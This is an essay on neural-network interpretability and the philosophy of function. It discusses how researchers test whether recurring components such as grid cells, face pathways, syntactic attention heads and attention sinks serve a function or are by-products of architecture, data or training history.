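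A researcher can retrain a network with a new random seed, which gives it different starting weights. The new network inherits nothing from the old one, but it usually has the same architecture, data and objective. If both networks contain the same component, any of these could explain it. To find out which does, the researcher can change one at a time and train again.

| Change to the training | If the component still forms | If it no longer forms |
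|---|---|---|
| New seed | It doesn't depend on one set of starting weights | Chance played a part |
| New objective | It doesn't need the old objective | The old objective helped to produce it |
| New data set | It doesn't depend on peculiarities of the old data | Something in the old data helped to produce it |
| New architecture | It doesn't depend on the old layout | The old layout made it possible or easier |
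| No training at all | The layout and random weights are enough | It needs training |

The number of runs also matters. If a component forms in half of all runs, a researcher who trains three networks has a one in eight chance of finding it in all three.

### Harder tasks and fewer solutions

Some networks resemble parts of the brain without having been trained on brain recordings. After they are trained on labelled photographs, the activity in their layers predicts how neurons in several visual areas of a monkey's brain respond to new pictures. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, explain this with the contravariance principle, which says that harder tasks have fewer solutions. There are many ways to tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer ways to recognise a thousand kinds of object in ordinary photographs. Two systems that can both do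 the harder task are therefore more likely to work alike.

Cao and Yamins define task A as harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B, so A can't have more solutions than B. They accept that this principle is a tautology but still draw practical advice from it. Neuroscientists often simplify a task to make it easier to study, but a simplified task may have many solutions that the brain doesn't use. Cao and Yamins recommend training networks on difficult, realistic tasks from the start. They also suggest using a network only just large enough for the task, since this leaves fewer ways to do it.

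A smaller set of solutions can be more varied than a larger one. Suppose we number ten designs so that similar designs have similar numbers. All ten solve the easy task, but only designs 1 and 10 solve the hard one. The numbers of two different solutions then differ by about 3.7 on average for the easy task and by 9 for the hard task. Researchers therefore have to find out by experiment whether the solutions to a hard task resemble each other.

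The definition also ranks two tasks only when every solution to one solves the other, so it can't be used to say whether recognising faces is harder than finding one's way home. And a shared task explains a shared structure only if both systems adapted to that task. Elber-Dorozko doubts that this holds for many of the tasks neuroscientists use.

Cao and Yamins acknowledge that not every task has a single solution. Evolution may have found one of several good designs by accident, so a network trained on the same task could look quite different from the brain. Their evidence that object recognition allows fewer solutions comes from comparisons in which untrained networks, shallower networks and layers matched with the wrong brain area all predicted the monkeys' neurons less well.

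### The direct-fit objection

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein argue in *Direct-fit to nature* (2020) that evolution, brains and artificial networks all adapt to their surroundings by blind adjustment, and that people mistake what this produces for the result of elegant design principles. A network with millions of weights and examples can predict well by interpolation, which means working out an answer from similar cases in the training data, without having to discover the rule that generated those cases.

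Hasson and colleagues trained a network of 902 neurons and about 180,600 weights on 10,000 points from a sine wave, with x between −5 and 5. The network predicted new points within this range almost perfectly but failed further from zero, where anyone who knew the formula would have succeeded. They then extended the range to between −15 and 15 and replaced the sine wave outside the middle section with an arbitrary wandering curve. After retraining, the same network could predict new points on this curve too. A researcher who looked inside the first network might well find activity that resembled a sine wave, but Hasson and colleagues think it would be there only because the training data contained one.

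Researchers trained a network on photographs with randomly shuffled labels. It memorised nearly all the labels but could not label new photographs. A second network with the same architecture, trained on the same photographs with the correct labels, scored about as well in training and could also label new photographs. Architecture and training score alone therefore don't determine how a network does its task.

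The sine example shows how a description of a component's job can be too broad. "Calculates the sine of x" implies that the network would be right when x is 12, and it isn't. "Fits this curve between −5 and 5" is more accurate. Similarly, "recognises faces" is too broad for the components of a network trained only on Western faces, because Hasson and colleagues expect such a network to do badly on East Asian faces.

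The example doesn't show that the components have no function. Natural selection has no foresight either, yet the facets of an insect's eye follow Barlow's square-root rule. It also doesn't show that networks never find a compact method, since the networks that learned modular addition found one. The objection is strongest against a researcher who finds a neat pattern in a network and doesn't check whether it came from the training data.

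### Faces and objects

The human brain has regions that specialise in recognising faces. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs and colleagues (2022) used artificial networks to test whether this specialisation is a good way to organise a visual system or an accident of evolution. According to *A tale of two lexica*, they first trained two networks with the same architecture, one on faces and one on objects. Each network did worse on the other's task than the network trained for that task.

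The researchers then trained networks on both tasks. These networks did both well and developed separate pathways for faces and objects, although nobody had built knowledge of faces into them. According to MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, the early stages of face recognition used general visual machinery and the final stages used components dedicated to faces, as in the brain. Nancy Kanwisher, one of the researchers, concluded that the brain has a separate system for faces because "that is what an optimized solution looks like".

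The most useful comparison replaced faces with food or cars. According to an abstract for a talk about the work, listed on World Wide, networks trained to recognise food or cars alongside objects separated the two tasks less than networks trained on faces and objects did. If any two tasks divided a network equally, we could learn nothing particular about faces from the division. The result also matches the brain, which apparently doesn't develop a comparable specialisation for food or cars.

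This supports Cao and Yamins, because a shared pair of tasks produced a similar organisation in networks and brains. But the data could also explain the result, since photographs of faces and cars differ in how they look as well as in what a network has to do with them. Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping the photographs the same and changing only the task, for example by training one network to say whose face is in the picture and another to say whether there is a face at all.

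In *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, Gupta and Dobs (2025) trained networks on different combinations of identifying faces, detecting faces, categorising objects and detecting objects to study why people see faces in things like clouds and electrical sockets. Networks optimised for both faces and objects developed a human-like tendency to see such faces, and whether the training included object categorisation affected this tendency. Again, the combination of tasks seems to matter more than experience with faces alone.

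Training may not be necessary for every sign of specialisation. In *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, Song, Baek and colleagues (2020) randomly shuffled the weights of AlexNet, an image network, and showed it faces and 15 other kinds of image. Some neurons in a late layer still responded selectively to faces, though no training objective could have made them do so. A large random network is likely to contain neurons that favour almost any class of picture, and preferring faces is a much weaker ability than telling one person from another. The two-task networks could recognise faces, so face-selective neurons in untrained networks don't account for that result. But a researcher who finds a "face neuron" in a trained network should look for similar neurons in an untrained one.

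An earlier study, *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics*, used such a control when comparing networks with the human brain. The architecture alone produced some similarity to the brain, but the order of a network's layers matched the order of the brain's visual areas only after training on real-world object categories.

### Grid cells

Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a part of the brain next to the hippocampus. Each one fires when the animal is at any of many places that form a regular hexagonal pattern across the ground. Within a group of these cells, called a module, every cell has the same pattern in a different position. The spacing of the pattern grows by a factor of about 1.4 from one module to the next.

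Neuroscientists think grid cells help with path integration, or keeping track of one's position by adding up one's own movements. In 2018, Banino and colleagues reported in *Nature* that grid-like patterns "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". If so, the task would explain the pattern.

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested such claims by training more than 11,000 networks. Each network had to work out its position in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square from a starting position and a series of velocities. The researchers varied the architecture, the training procedure, the seed and the form of the answer, concentrating on settings close to those that had produced grid cells before. They counted a network as possibly having grid cells if even one of its units scored highly on a standard measure of hexagonal patterns.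 Most networks learned to find their position to within 10 centimetres, but few had any grid-like units.

Whether grid cells formed depended mostly on how the networks had to report their position. Grid cells did not form when the networks gave coordinates, or when each output unit had to be most active at one place and fade smoothly with distance. They did form when each output unit's activity also had to fall below its usual level in a ring around its place, but only for particular versions of this pattern.

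The ring matters because it favours patterns of a certain size. We can describe it by subtracting a wide bump of activity from a narrow one. If the widths are n and w, and both bumps have the same total activity, the strength of repeating waves with frequency k is

e^(−n²k²/2) − e^(−w²k²/2)

Without the second term, the strength is greatest when k is 0, so nothing repeats. If w is twice n, the strength is greatest for waves about 6.5 times as long as n, or about 78 centimetres when n is 12 centimetres. A network can reproduce these outputs efficiently with units whose activity repeats at this distance, and doubling both widths doubles the distance. In the trained networks, the grid spacing also grew with the output width the researchers chose. Nearly every network had only one module, whereas brains have several.

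Schaeffer and colleagues also trained networks whose output units were more like the brain's place cells, the neurons they imitate. Place cells vary in the size of the area they respond to, and many respond to more than one area. Networks with this variety found their position just as accurately but had no grid cells. In 1,086 runs with a closely related form of output, only one surpassed the grid scores that the usual form gave, and two runs that differed from that run only in the random seed scored poorly.

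Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that these results agreed with their theory, which predicts when grid cells should and shouldn't form. Their paper *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* explains the hexagonal pattern partly by a rule that the units' activity can't be negative.

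Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, replied that this is a theory about the outputs and not about path integration. Networks that receive no information about movement can also develop grid patterns if they are trained to reproduce the same outputs. Schaeffer and colleagues also examined the other group's new code, which produced square grids from smooth outputs without rings. When they reduced dropout or changed the learning rate, the grids disappeared, but the networks could still find their position.

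These results count against the claim that path integration alone leads to grid cells, even though Sorscher and colleagues may be right that their theory predicts most of them. Training on the same task with a different form of output gave a different solution, and grid cells also appeared without the task. Hasson and colleagues' point about the sine wave applies here, because the researchers had put a preferred spacing into the training targets and then found it in the network.

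Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, take a more favourable view of the wider research. They don't think the need for carefully chosen settings is fatal, since the brain might use those settings. They consider it more serious that nobody has observed place cells with the required ring, and that models of this kind without path integration produce cells with two orientations 30 degrees apart, which real modules don't have.

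Dorrell and Whittington argue that path integration explains why the cells in a module share one pattern. If a cell fired at ten scattered places and the animal stepped north while the cell was active, the cell that should fire next could differ for each place. If all the cells in the module have the same pattern in different positions, the next cell is always the one whose pattern lies one step further north. A code for position that only has to be accurate and economical doesn't need this arrangement. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that models reproduce several modules when they combine path integration, biological limits such as energy use and non-negative activity, and an accurate code for position that other cells can read in a nonlinear way.

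They also cite evidence from animals. Removing a type of receptor from part of the brain disrupted grid cells but left other cells that respond to position intact, and the animals became worse at path integration. Grid cells can therefore contribute to path integration even if networks trained on it rarely develop them.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that path integration is "not a sufficiently constraining task". Cao and Yamins could accept this, since their principle predicts similar solutions only when a task is difficult enough. (Yamins also co-wrote the 2022 reply with Sorscher.) But we can use the principle to make predictions only if we can measure a task's difficulty before seeing whether networks trained on it turn out alike.

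The dispute also affects the use of brain recordings as evidence. Some navigation networks predicted the activity of neurons in mice almost as well as recordings from other mice did, yet networks of this type have few grid cells. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that networks predict well when their activity varies in many independent directions, because this gives a regression more to work with. They measured the number of directions as

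(sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

Two directions with equal variance give a value of 2, while variances of 9 and 1 give 1.2. Networks with higher values predicted the mouse neurons better. Schaeffer and colleagues warned that this correlation wasn't strong evidence, but other groups found similar relationships in monkey vision and human hearing. A comparison like Cao and Yamins' is therefore more convincing if the control networks have equally varied activity.

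### Connection costs and separate modules

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, asked why biological networks so often consist of modules, clusters with many connections inside them and few between them. They simulated the evolution of small networks by random mutation and selection instead of gradient descent. Each network received eight pixels as input and had to output whether the left and right halves both contained an object. A network can do this by checking each half separately and then combining the results.

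In one version of the experiment, selection depended only on the share of correct answers. In the other, it also favoured networks with shorter connections, but only 25% of the time. The researchers ran each version 50 times, with 1,000 networks evolving for 25,000 generations.

Each network's modularity was scored by dividing it into the modules that fitted it best, then comparing the number of connections inside the modules with the number expected by chance. The median score was 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 without it. The best division put the left and right pixels in different modules in 56% of the runs with a cost, and in none of the runs without one.

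A further search by Clune and colleagues explains the difference. It found networks that answered every question correctly at many levels of modularity, so selecting for correct answers alone did not favor modules. Among these networks, those with the lowest connection penalty were highly modular. The penalty also made good solutions easier to find, perhaps because it left fewer connections to adjust. The median network answered every question correctly with the penalty and 98% without it.

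The researchers tested several other explanations. Mutations that removed connections ten times as often as they added them did not produce modules. With a connection cost, modularity still rose when the pixels were placed at random, so it didn't depend on separating the left and right pixels. It also rose, though less, on a task that requires information from all eight pixels. Connection costs therefore produce some modularity whatever the task, but the task influences how much there is and where the divisions fall.

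We therefore need different explanations for what a module does and why it is separate. A module that detects objects on the left helps the network answer correctly, so on a selected-effects account it can have that function. Its separation from the right-hand module came from the cost of connections. Clune and colleagues point out that this separation turned out to be useful, though they say it is tempting to call it a spandrel, or side effect. When they changed the question from whether there was an object on both sides to whether there was one on either side, networks that had evolved with a connection cost needed a median of 3 generations to adapt, compared with 65 for those that had evolved without it. Selection could later favour modularity for this reason, even if it began as a side effect.

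The result is a problem for the view that a task alone determines a network's structure, but it fits a broader version of Cao and Yamins' argument, which allows that modellers may need to add limits such as the length of wiring. The result also suggests another experiment on faces and objects. Researchers could train the same network with and without a penalty on large weights, which discourages strong connections rather than long ones, and see whether its separate pathways still form.

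### When recurrence is evidence of a function

Induction heads in language models are the clearest case of a recurring component. Researchers have found them in transformers of many sizes and in repeated training runs of the same small model. Chance is unlikely to explain why so many networks have the same component.

But these networks are less independent than their number suggests. They are all transformers, and most learned from human text, which is full of repetition. The parts they share may therefore come from this common background, much as bats and people share bones inherited from a common ancestor. Olsson and colleagues tested the role of architecture by changing it, which let even one-layer models learn from context. The architecture therefore affects whether a model can do this job, and the objective favors doing it when the model can. A matching experiment would remove the repetition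 from the training text. If induction heads form because they predict repetition, they should then be much weaker or fail to form.

Whether a component recurs also depends on how precisely we describe it. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that any network that can find ripe apples in colour photographs will need some representation of round red objects, but it can spread that information across its neurons in many ways. Networks that learn modular addition repeatedly place numbers on circles, but some use the clock method and others use the pizza method. Recurrence in such cases supports a claim about the information the task requires, but not necessarily about one neuron or one method.

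Recurrence is good evidence that a component has a function when the component still appears after changes of seed, data and architecture, disappears when the objective no longer rewards its effect, and has an effect that lowers the loss. If it disappears after a change that leaves performance intact, as grid cells did when the form of the output changed, the task doesn't require it and something else in the set-up must help to explain it. It may still be useful in the networks that have it. Even a component that appears in every run may have several effects, just as every vertebrate heart both pumps blood and makes a sound, so we still need to know which effect mattered.

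## How can a functional part be told from a by-product or a leftover?

A component that forms in every training run may still be a side effect of the architecture or a leftover from an earlier stage of training. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop, argued in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) that people who look only at the finished network have trouble telling such components from functional ones. She compares them to Europeans who believed that a bird with a cuckoo's egg in its nest was honoured to raise the guest. Once Darwin asked how such habits had evolved, it seemed more likely that the cuckoo was tricking the bird.

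"Interpretability creationism" is Saphra's name for explaining a trained network without considering how training produced it. The results can resemble the untested stories that Gould and Lewontin complained about in biology, and earlier checkpoints would refute some of them. There are at least three ways to be wrong about a component that seems to have formed for a job it does now:

- It may never have lowered the loss. The weights attached to pixels that are always black are an example.
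- It may be a leftover, which lowered the loss once but no longer does. Saphra's biological example is the human tailbone.
- It may be reused, meaning that it formed because of one effect and now lowers the loss through another. Some dinosaurs had feathers long before any of their descendants flew.

A reused component has a present function on most accounts, and the mistake is only about its origin. In the other two cases, the component may have no function.

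### Readable features in random networks

Much recent work on language models relies on sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which may be active at once. To check whether a feature means anything, researchers often have a language model describe the text that activates it. They then give the language model passages with certain words marked and have it judge from the description whether those words activated the feature. If its judgments are accurate, the feature counts as interpretable.

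Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this test to networks that had learned nothing. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version they replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the average and spread of the originals. In another they used the models' weights from before the first step of training. They then trained sparse autoencoders on each version and scored a random sample of 100 features from each.

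The trained versions of the smallest models scored higher than the random versions, as Anthropic's researchers had found earlier in a one-layer transformer. In the largest model, the two versions' scores overlapped, so a high score in a large model is not enough to show that training produced the feature.

A language model normally represents a word by the same list of numbers each time it occurs. In a control experiment, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but gave each word a new random list at every occurrence, and the scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that random networks preserve enough information about which word is present for an autoencoder to find features that respond to particular words. Heap and colleagues also suspect that random networks can make activations sparser than the text alone would, but leave the exact explanation open.

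Trained and random networks did differ in the variety of words that activated a feature. Heap and colleagues measured this by entropy, which is 0 bits for a feature that responds to a single word and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained networks but stayed low in random ones. The better evidence of learning is a feature that responds to many different words and still has an accurate description. High entropy alone isn't enough, because the features in the control experiment also had it and meant nothing.

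Nothing in a random network formed because it lowered the loss. A similar feature in a trained network may still be useful, since something that was there from the start may have become useful during training. The random baseline only shows that a readable label is poor evidence of a function.

### Following a feature from checkpoint to checkpoint

To find out whether training produced a feature, researchers have to recognise it in earlier saved versions of the network, called checkpoints. If they train a separate sparse autoencoder for each checkpoint, they get a separate list of features each time and have to guess which ones correspond.

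Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, solved this with a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder that reads many checkpoints at once. It produces a single list of feature activations for each word of a text. From this list it rebuilds the activations of every checkpoint θ separately:

activations at θ ≈ f₁d₁(θ) + f₂d₂(θ) + … + a constant

Here f₁ is the activation of feature 1, which is the same for all checkpoints, and d₁(θ) is the direction that represents the feature at checkpoint θ. The crosscoder is trained with a penalty that grows with f₁ and with the length of d₁(θ), so the length stays near zero at checkpoints where the feature doesn't help. The length therefore measures how strongly the feature is present. If f₁ is 2 and the lengths at three successive checkpoints are 0, 0.1 and 1, the feature's contributions have sizes 0, 0.2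 and 2.

Ge and colleagues applied the method to the middle layer of two Pythia models, using 32 checkpoints from each. Most features followed one of two patterns. Some existed before training began, dropped suddenly and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Others began to form around step 1,000, and most of these lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Features that respond to the previous word appeared mainly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and those involved in continuing repeated sequences mainly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order makes sense because induction heads need information about the previous word.

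More complex features also tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31 in a sample of 100 features. A language model had assigned the complexity scores.

The features' directions also changed: after about step 1,000, most were almost at right angles to their earlier directions, and they kept turning slowly. A researcher who looked at step 500 for a direction taken from the finished model would probably not find it, even if the model already represented the same thing in another way.

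The features that fade are natural candidates for by-products of the random starting weights. But the length of a direction shows only how much of the activations a feature accounts for, and later components may not use that feature. A leftover could stay strong for a long time if nothing in training acted to weaken it. Ge and colleagues therefore also estimated how much each feature affected performance on particular tasks, such as matching a verb to its subject, and checked the estimates by removing the highest-ranked features. These tests link a feature to a chosen ability, but researchers would need to repeat them with the loss on ordinary text to link it to the training objective.

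### Suppressing a pattern during training

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) went further and changed how a component developed during training. They studied BERT, a language model that learns by guessing hidden words in a text. In trained BERT models, some attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. In a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, for example, one head may connect "nests" with "builds" and another may connect it with "ugly". Chen and colleagues call this pattern syntactic attention structure.

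There was reason to doubt that BERT needs the pattern. Among models trained from different random seeds, those with more of it were no better at grammar. But the timing suggested that BERT might need it. The pattern appeared abruptly during a steep fall in the loss, between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps, and the models' grammar improved soon afterwards.

To test whether the pattern was responsible, they added a term to the loss:

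total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (sum of attention between grammatically linked words)

A positive λ suppresses the pattern and a negative one encourages it. With λ at 0.001, a text with 500 linked pairs, each with an attention weight of 0.4, would get a penalty of 0.2. The table gives the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds. The grammar score is the share of sentence pairs in which the model ranked the grammatical sentence higher, so guessing would give 0.5.

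| Syntactic attention | Ordinary loss | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |

Suppressing the pattern throughout training made the models worse at grammar and at predicting words, which is much better evidence of a function than finding the pattern in a finished model. Encouraging the pattern helped at first but worsened the final loss even more than suppressing it did, so more of a useful structure is not necessarily better.

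Briefly suppressing syntactic attention gave a slightly lower loss than not suppressing it, though the difference was no longer significant after longer training. Chen and colleagues think brief suppression helped because syntactic attention competes with another strategy, which appeared after about 6,000 steps when they penalized syntactic attention. If they lifted the penalty well before the other strategy formed, syntactic attention still appeared, but if they lifted it afterwards, syntactic attention never made its usual sudden jump. Lifting the penalty while the other strategy was forming produced the worst models.

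The penalty may instead have done damage by keeping the heads from attending to some of the most useful words in the sentence, since grammatically linked words are also often close together and informative about each other. A good control would penalise attention between pairs of words that are equally close and informative but not grammatically linked. If that did as much harm, the grammatical links would explain little of the damage.

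Chen and colleagues also explain how a leftover could pass an ablation test. Suppose one component adds 3 to a signal, for a reason that mattered only early in training, and a later component subtracts 3 to cancel it. Removing either component throws the signal off by 3 and may do serious damage, but removing both changes nothing. A researcher who ablates one component at a time would conclude that the network needs each of them.

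They only suggest that syntactic attention may be a leftover. A better example comes from networks that learn modular addition. Their memorising components remain for a short time after the rotation circuit is complete, until training removes them. Someone who studied a checkpoint from that time could easily mistake these components for an essential part of the method.

### Reuse after fine-tuning

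Developers often fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. This training has a new objective, and the model's existing components can be reused to meet it.

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions of it. Each model read a text listing the contents of seven boxes, beginning, for example, "The apple is in box F, the computer is in box Q", and then had to complete "Box F contains the". Llama-7B was right 66% of the time. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic reached 82%, although arithmetic problems don't involve tracking objects in boxes.

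In Llama-7B, the researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads that could do the task as well as the whole model with the activity of all other heads replaced by averages. Some heads in the circuit locate the relevant object in the text and pass on its position. Others use that position to find the object and raise the score of its name.

They then tested the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models. In a version fine-tuned on conversations, these heads achieved 97% of the full model's accuracy. In the arithmetic versions they achieved 88% and 89%, and a new search found larger circuits of 175 heads that included most of the original 72. Random sets of heads had almost no accuracy. Copying activations from the circuit of a fine-tuned model into Llama-7B improved its accuracy, which suggests that fine-tuning had made the original mechanism work better.

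Fine-tuning therefore kept the circuit, strengthened it and added to it. This isn't yet a case like feathers, because the heads had the same job before and after fine-tuning. In the arithmetic models, keeping track of positions may also help with long calculations. If so, fine-tuning may have strengthened these heads because they lowered the loss on arithmetic, and better memory for boxes would be a by-product. To find out, researchers could remove the heads from a fine-tuned model and measure its loss on arithmetic problems. They could also remove them from Llama-7B before fine-tuning and see whether it learned arithmetic more slowly.

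### Attention sinks

Many attention heads give most of their attention to the first token of a text, whatever that token is. (A token is a word, a piece of a word or a special marker, such as one marking the start of the text.) Researchers call this first token an attention sink. It is hard to tell whether sinks have a function, because the pattern is extremely common but looks wasteful, and researchers disagree about why it exists.

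One explanation concerns softmax, the formula that turns a head's scores for earlier tokens into attention weights:

weight of token j = e^(score of j) / (sum of e^(score) over all available tokens)

An attention head's weights always add up to 1, so the head must give weight to some tokens even when none is relevant. Suppose there are ten irrelevant tokens. If all ten have a score of 0, each gets a weight of 0.1, and the head passes on an average of the information from all ten. If the first token has a score of 7 and the others stay at 0, the first gets a weight of 0.99. If the information that the head reads from that token is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the network's calculation.

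Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, tested this by replacing softmax with a function that weighs each token separately, so that the weights don't have to add up to 1. In small models, the share of heads with a sink fell from 18% to less than 1%, and the loss fell from 3.73 to 3.70. In a model with a billion parameters, the share fell from 45% to about 2%, and the loss rose from 3.07 to 3.10. When they kept the new function but forced the weights to add up to 1, the sinks came back. This is strong evidence that this requirement helps cause sinks. Gu and colleagues said it was unclear whether sinks make a model better at its tasks.

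In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that attention sinks, where heads direct much of their attention to the first token, are useful. Attention mixes information from different tokens, and after many layers the network may no longer be able to tell the tokens apart. A sink would reduce this mixing because the first token carries almost no information. Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect through Gemma 7B. The change spread much further when they removed the marker that opens the text. Their theory also predicts more sinks in models that are larger or trained on longer texts, and they found both. By a strict measure, 46% of heads had a sink in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, compared with 78% in the 405-billion-parameter version.

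Part of their case is much weaker. They reason that because sinks are widespread, and nobody designed training to produce them, "they must provide an important mechanism for processing the context". But by-products can be widespread too, as spandrels are in domed churches.

The paper's results on small models also reveal a problem with the Gemma experiment. In models trained with the opening marker always in first place, removing it eliminated the sinks and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Models trained without the marker fixed in first place formed a sink on whatever token came first, and their loss without the marker was about 2.70. The marker is thus essential only to models trained with it there. Some of the disturbance in Gemma may likewise have come from removing something that was always present in training, whether or not sinks are useful because they limit mixing.

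The two explanations are compatible. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) considered a task in which a head must output the average of the tokens so far when a trigger appears, and zero otherwise. Ran-Milo proved that a one-layer softmax model can do this almost perfectly only if it puts nearly all its attention on the first token whenever there is no trigger. Without the requirement that attention weights add up to 1, a model can do the task with no sink. The sink in this task therefore exists because of softmax, but it is also useful because it gives the head a way to do nothing. Gemma has a head of this type, which responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the opening marker.

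Gu and colleagues gave heads a different way to do nothing by adding an extra slot that always contributed zero when attended to. The sinks moved from the first token to this slot, and the loss hardly changed. In Richard Wang's *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026), a similar slot lowered the loss by 0.0185 in models with 10 million parameters and by 0.0052 in models with 124 million. These gains are small, as one would expect if attending to the first token already let heads do nothing fairly well.

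*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) instead let each head turn its output down according to the current token. This reduced the attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) also suppressed sinks without making a model worse at predicting text.

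I think these results suggest that heads benefit from some way to contribute nothing, though models don't need a sink on the first token for this.

It is still unclear whether contributing nothing helps *because* it limits mixing, since the head may simply have nothing relevant to add. Ran-Milo's one-layer models form sinks even though they have no later layers where mixing could build up, so limiting repeated mixing can't be the only reason sinks form. Two further experiments would help settle this.

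The first experiment would keep softmax and penalise attention sinks on any token throughout training, without giving heads a substitute. The loss should rise if sinks are useful and stay the same if they are just a side effect of softmax. If Barbero and colleagues are right, the increase should be largest in deep models trained on long texts.

The other experiment would repeat the test with "greatest" and "best" in models that were trained without softmax and have no sinks. These models predict text about as well as ordinary ones, so if too much mixing is harmful, they must limit it in some other way, and the changed word should have only a limited effect on other tokens. If the change spreads freely, limiting mixing is probably not the function of sinks.

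Researchers also have to check that they are studying only one phenomenon. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found two kinds of sink in transformers that process images. The two would look the same on a map of where the heads attend. In the first kind, the information that heads read from the sink was less than a fifth of the usual size, and replacing it with zero made little difference. In the second, it was of normal size, and the heads used it to send the same information to many parts of the image. Letting heads turn down their output eliminated sinks of the first kind but increased the number of the second.

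### Does the origin of a component matter?

An engineer who wants to predict what a model will do could object that all this history is beside the point. An accidental copy of a trained network would, after all, behave exactly like the original. What a component does now should therefore matter more than how it got there. Saphra partly agrees. She accepts that researchers can show that a neuron responds to some property without looking at its training, much as people knew that eyes are for seeing long before Darwin. (She adds that they were equally sure the brain was for cooling.)

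The objection is right about what determines a network's behaviour, but researchers never test a component on every possible input. Several descriptions of its function will usually fit the tests they have run but predict different behaviour on other inputs. The component's training history can help researchers choose between them. If a head formed just as the model began to predict closing brackets in computer code, code is an obvious place to test it next, even if researchers first noticed the head when the model was processing a poem.

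A model's training history also helps predict how further training will change it. Saphra and her colleagues trained text classifiers with different random seeds and found that they fell into distinct clusters, which handled new kinds of text differently. Checkpoints showed that some models moved to the better cluster during training, but those at the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it. This suggests that the worse cluster was not made up only of slower models that would eventually join the better one. Such evidence is more useful to a developer deciding whether to keep training a poor classifier than a detailed description of its current weights.

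### A sequence of tests

Suppose a researcher has found a component and has a job in mind for it. The following tests start with the cheapest.

A researcher can test whether training produced a component by applying the method that found it to networks with random weights, preferably both the model's own starting weights and random weights with the same spread as the trained ones. If components in these networks score as well, the score is not evidence that training produced the original component. The researcher then needs a stricter measure, such as whether the component responds to many different words with a common meaning.

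**2. Researchers can measure the component's effect on the loss at a series of checkpoints** by removing it from each one and recording how much the loss on ordinary text rises. Recording the rise separately for different kinds of text helps. The made-up figures below show possible results for four components.

| Component | Step 1,000 | Step 10,000 | Step 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never useful | 0 | 0 | 0 |
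| Leftover | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Reused | 0.05, all on repeated phrases | 0.04, on both | 0.05, all on computer code |
| Same job throughout | 0.01, all on repeated phrases | 0.04, all on repeated phrases | 0.05, all on repeated phrases |

A crosscoder can help find the same feature at each checkpoint, and Loss Change Allocation can show whether changes to the component's weights were lowering the loss. Removing one component at a time can still mislead. A useful part can look unnecessary because backup components compensate when it is removed, and a leftover that another component cancels will look useful. The researcher should therefore also remove components in pairs or groups when they seem to interact.

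**3. Suppression during training.** If the component helps the network learn, suppressing it during training should make the loss higher or slower to fall, especially on inputs relevant to its proposed function. Varying the length of suppression is worthwhile because Chen and colleagues found opposite effects at three thousand and a hundred thousand steps. The researcher also needs several seeds and a control that suppresses something similar but unrelated. This test takes a lot of compute on a large model, so most researchers will have to use a smaller one and hope the result carries over.

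**4. The component may have a cause other than its usefulness.** Possible causes include softmax, a penalty on large weights, the random starting values and quirks in the training data. To test one, the researcher changes it, keeps the objective the same and trains again. If the component disappears and the loss doesn't rise, the network didn't need it in that form. Before calling it a by-product, the researcher should check whether something else has taken over its job, as the extra slot did when the sinks moved away from the first token.

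## Can a component malfunction or misrepresent?

Garson calls functions normative, meaning that a part can have a function it is unable to perform, as when someone breaks an arm skiing. Selected-effects theories allow a part to keep its function after an injury because they hold that the function comes from the part's past, which the injury doesn't change.

These theories also have to consider the conditions in which selection favoured the part's effect. Lungs helped our ancestors survive by taking oxygen from air. A drowning person's lungs take in no oxygen, although at first nothing is wrong with them. A part can therefore fail because it has changed or because the conditions differ from those in which it was useful. The term "malfunction" is clearest when used only for failures caused by a fault in the part.

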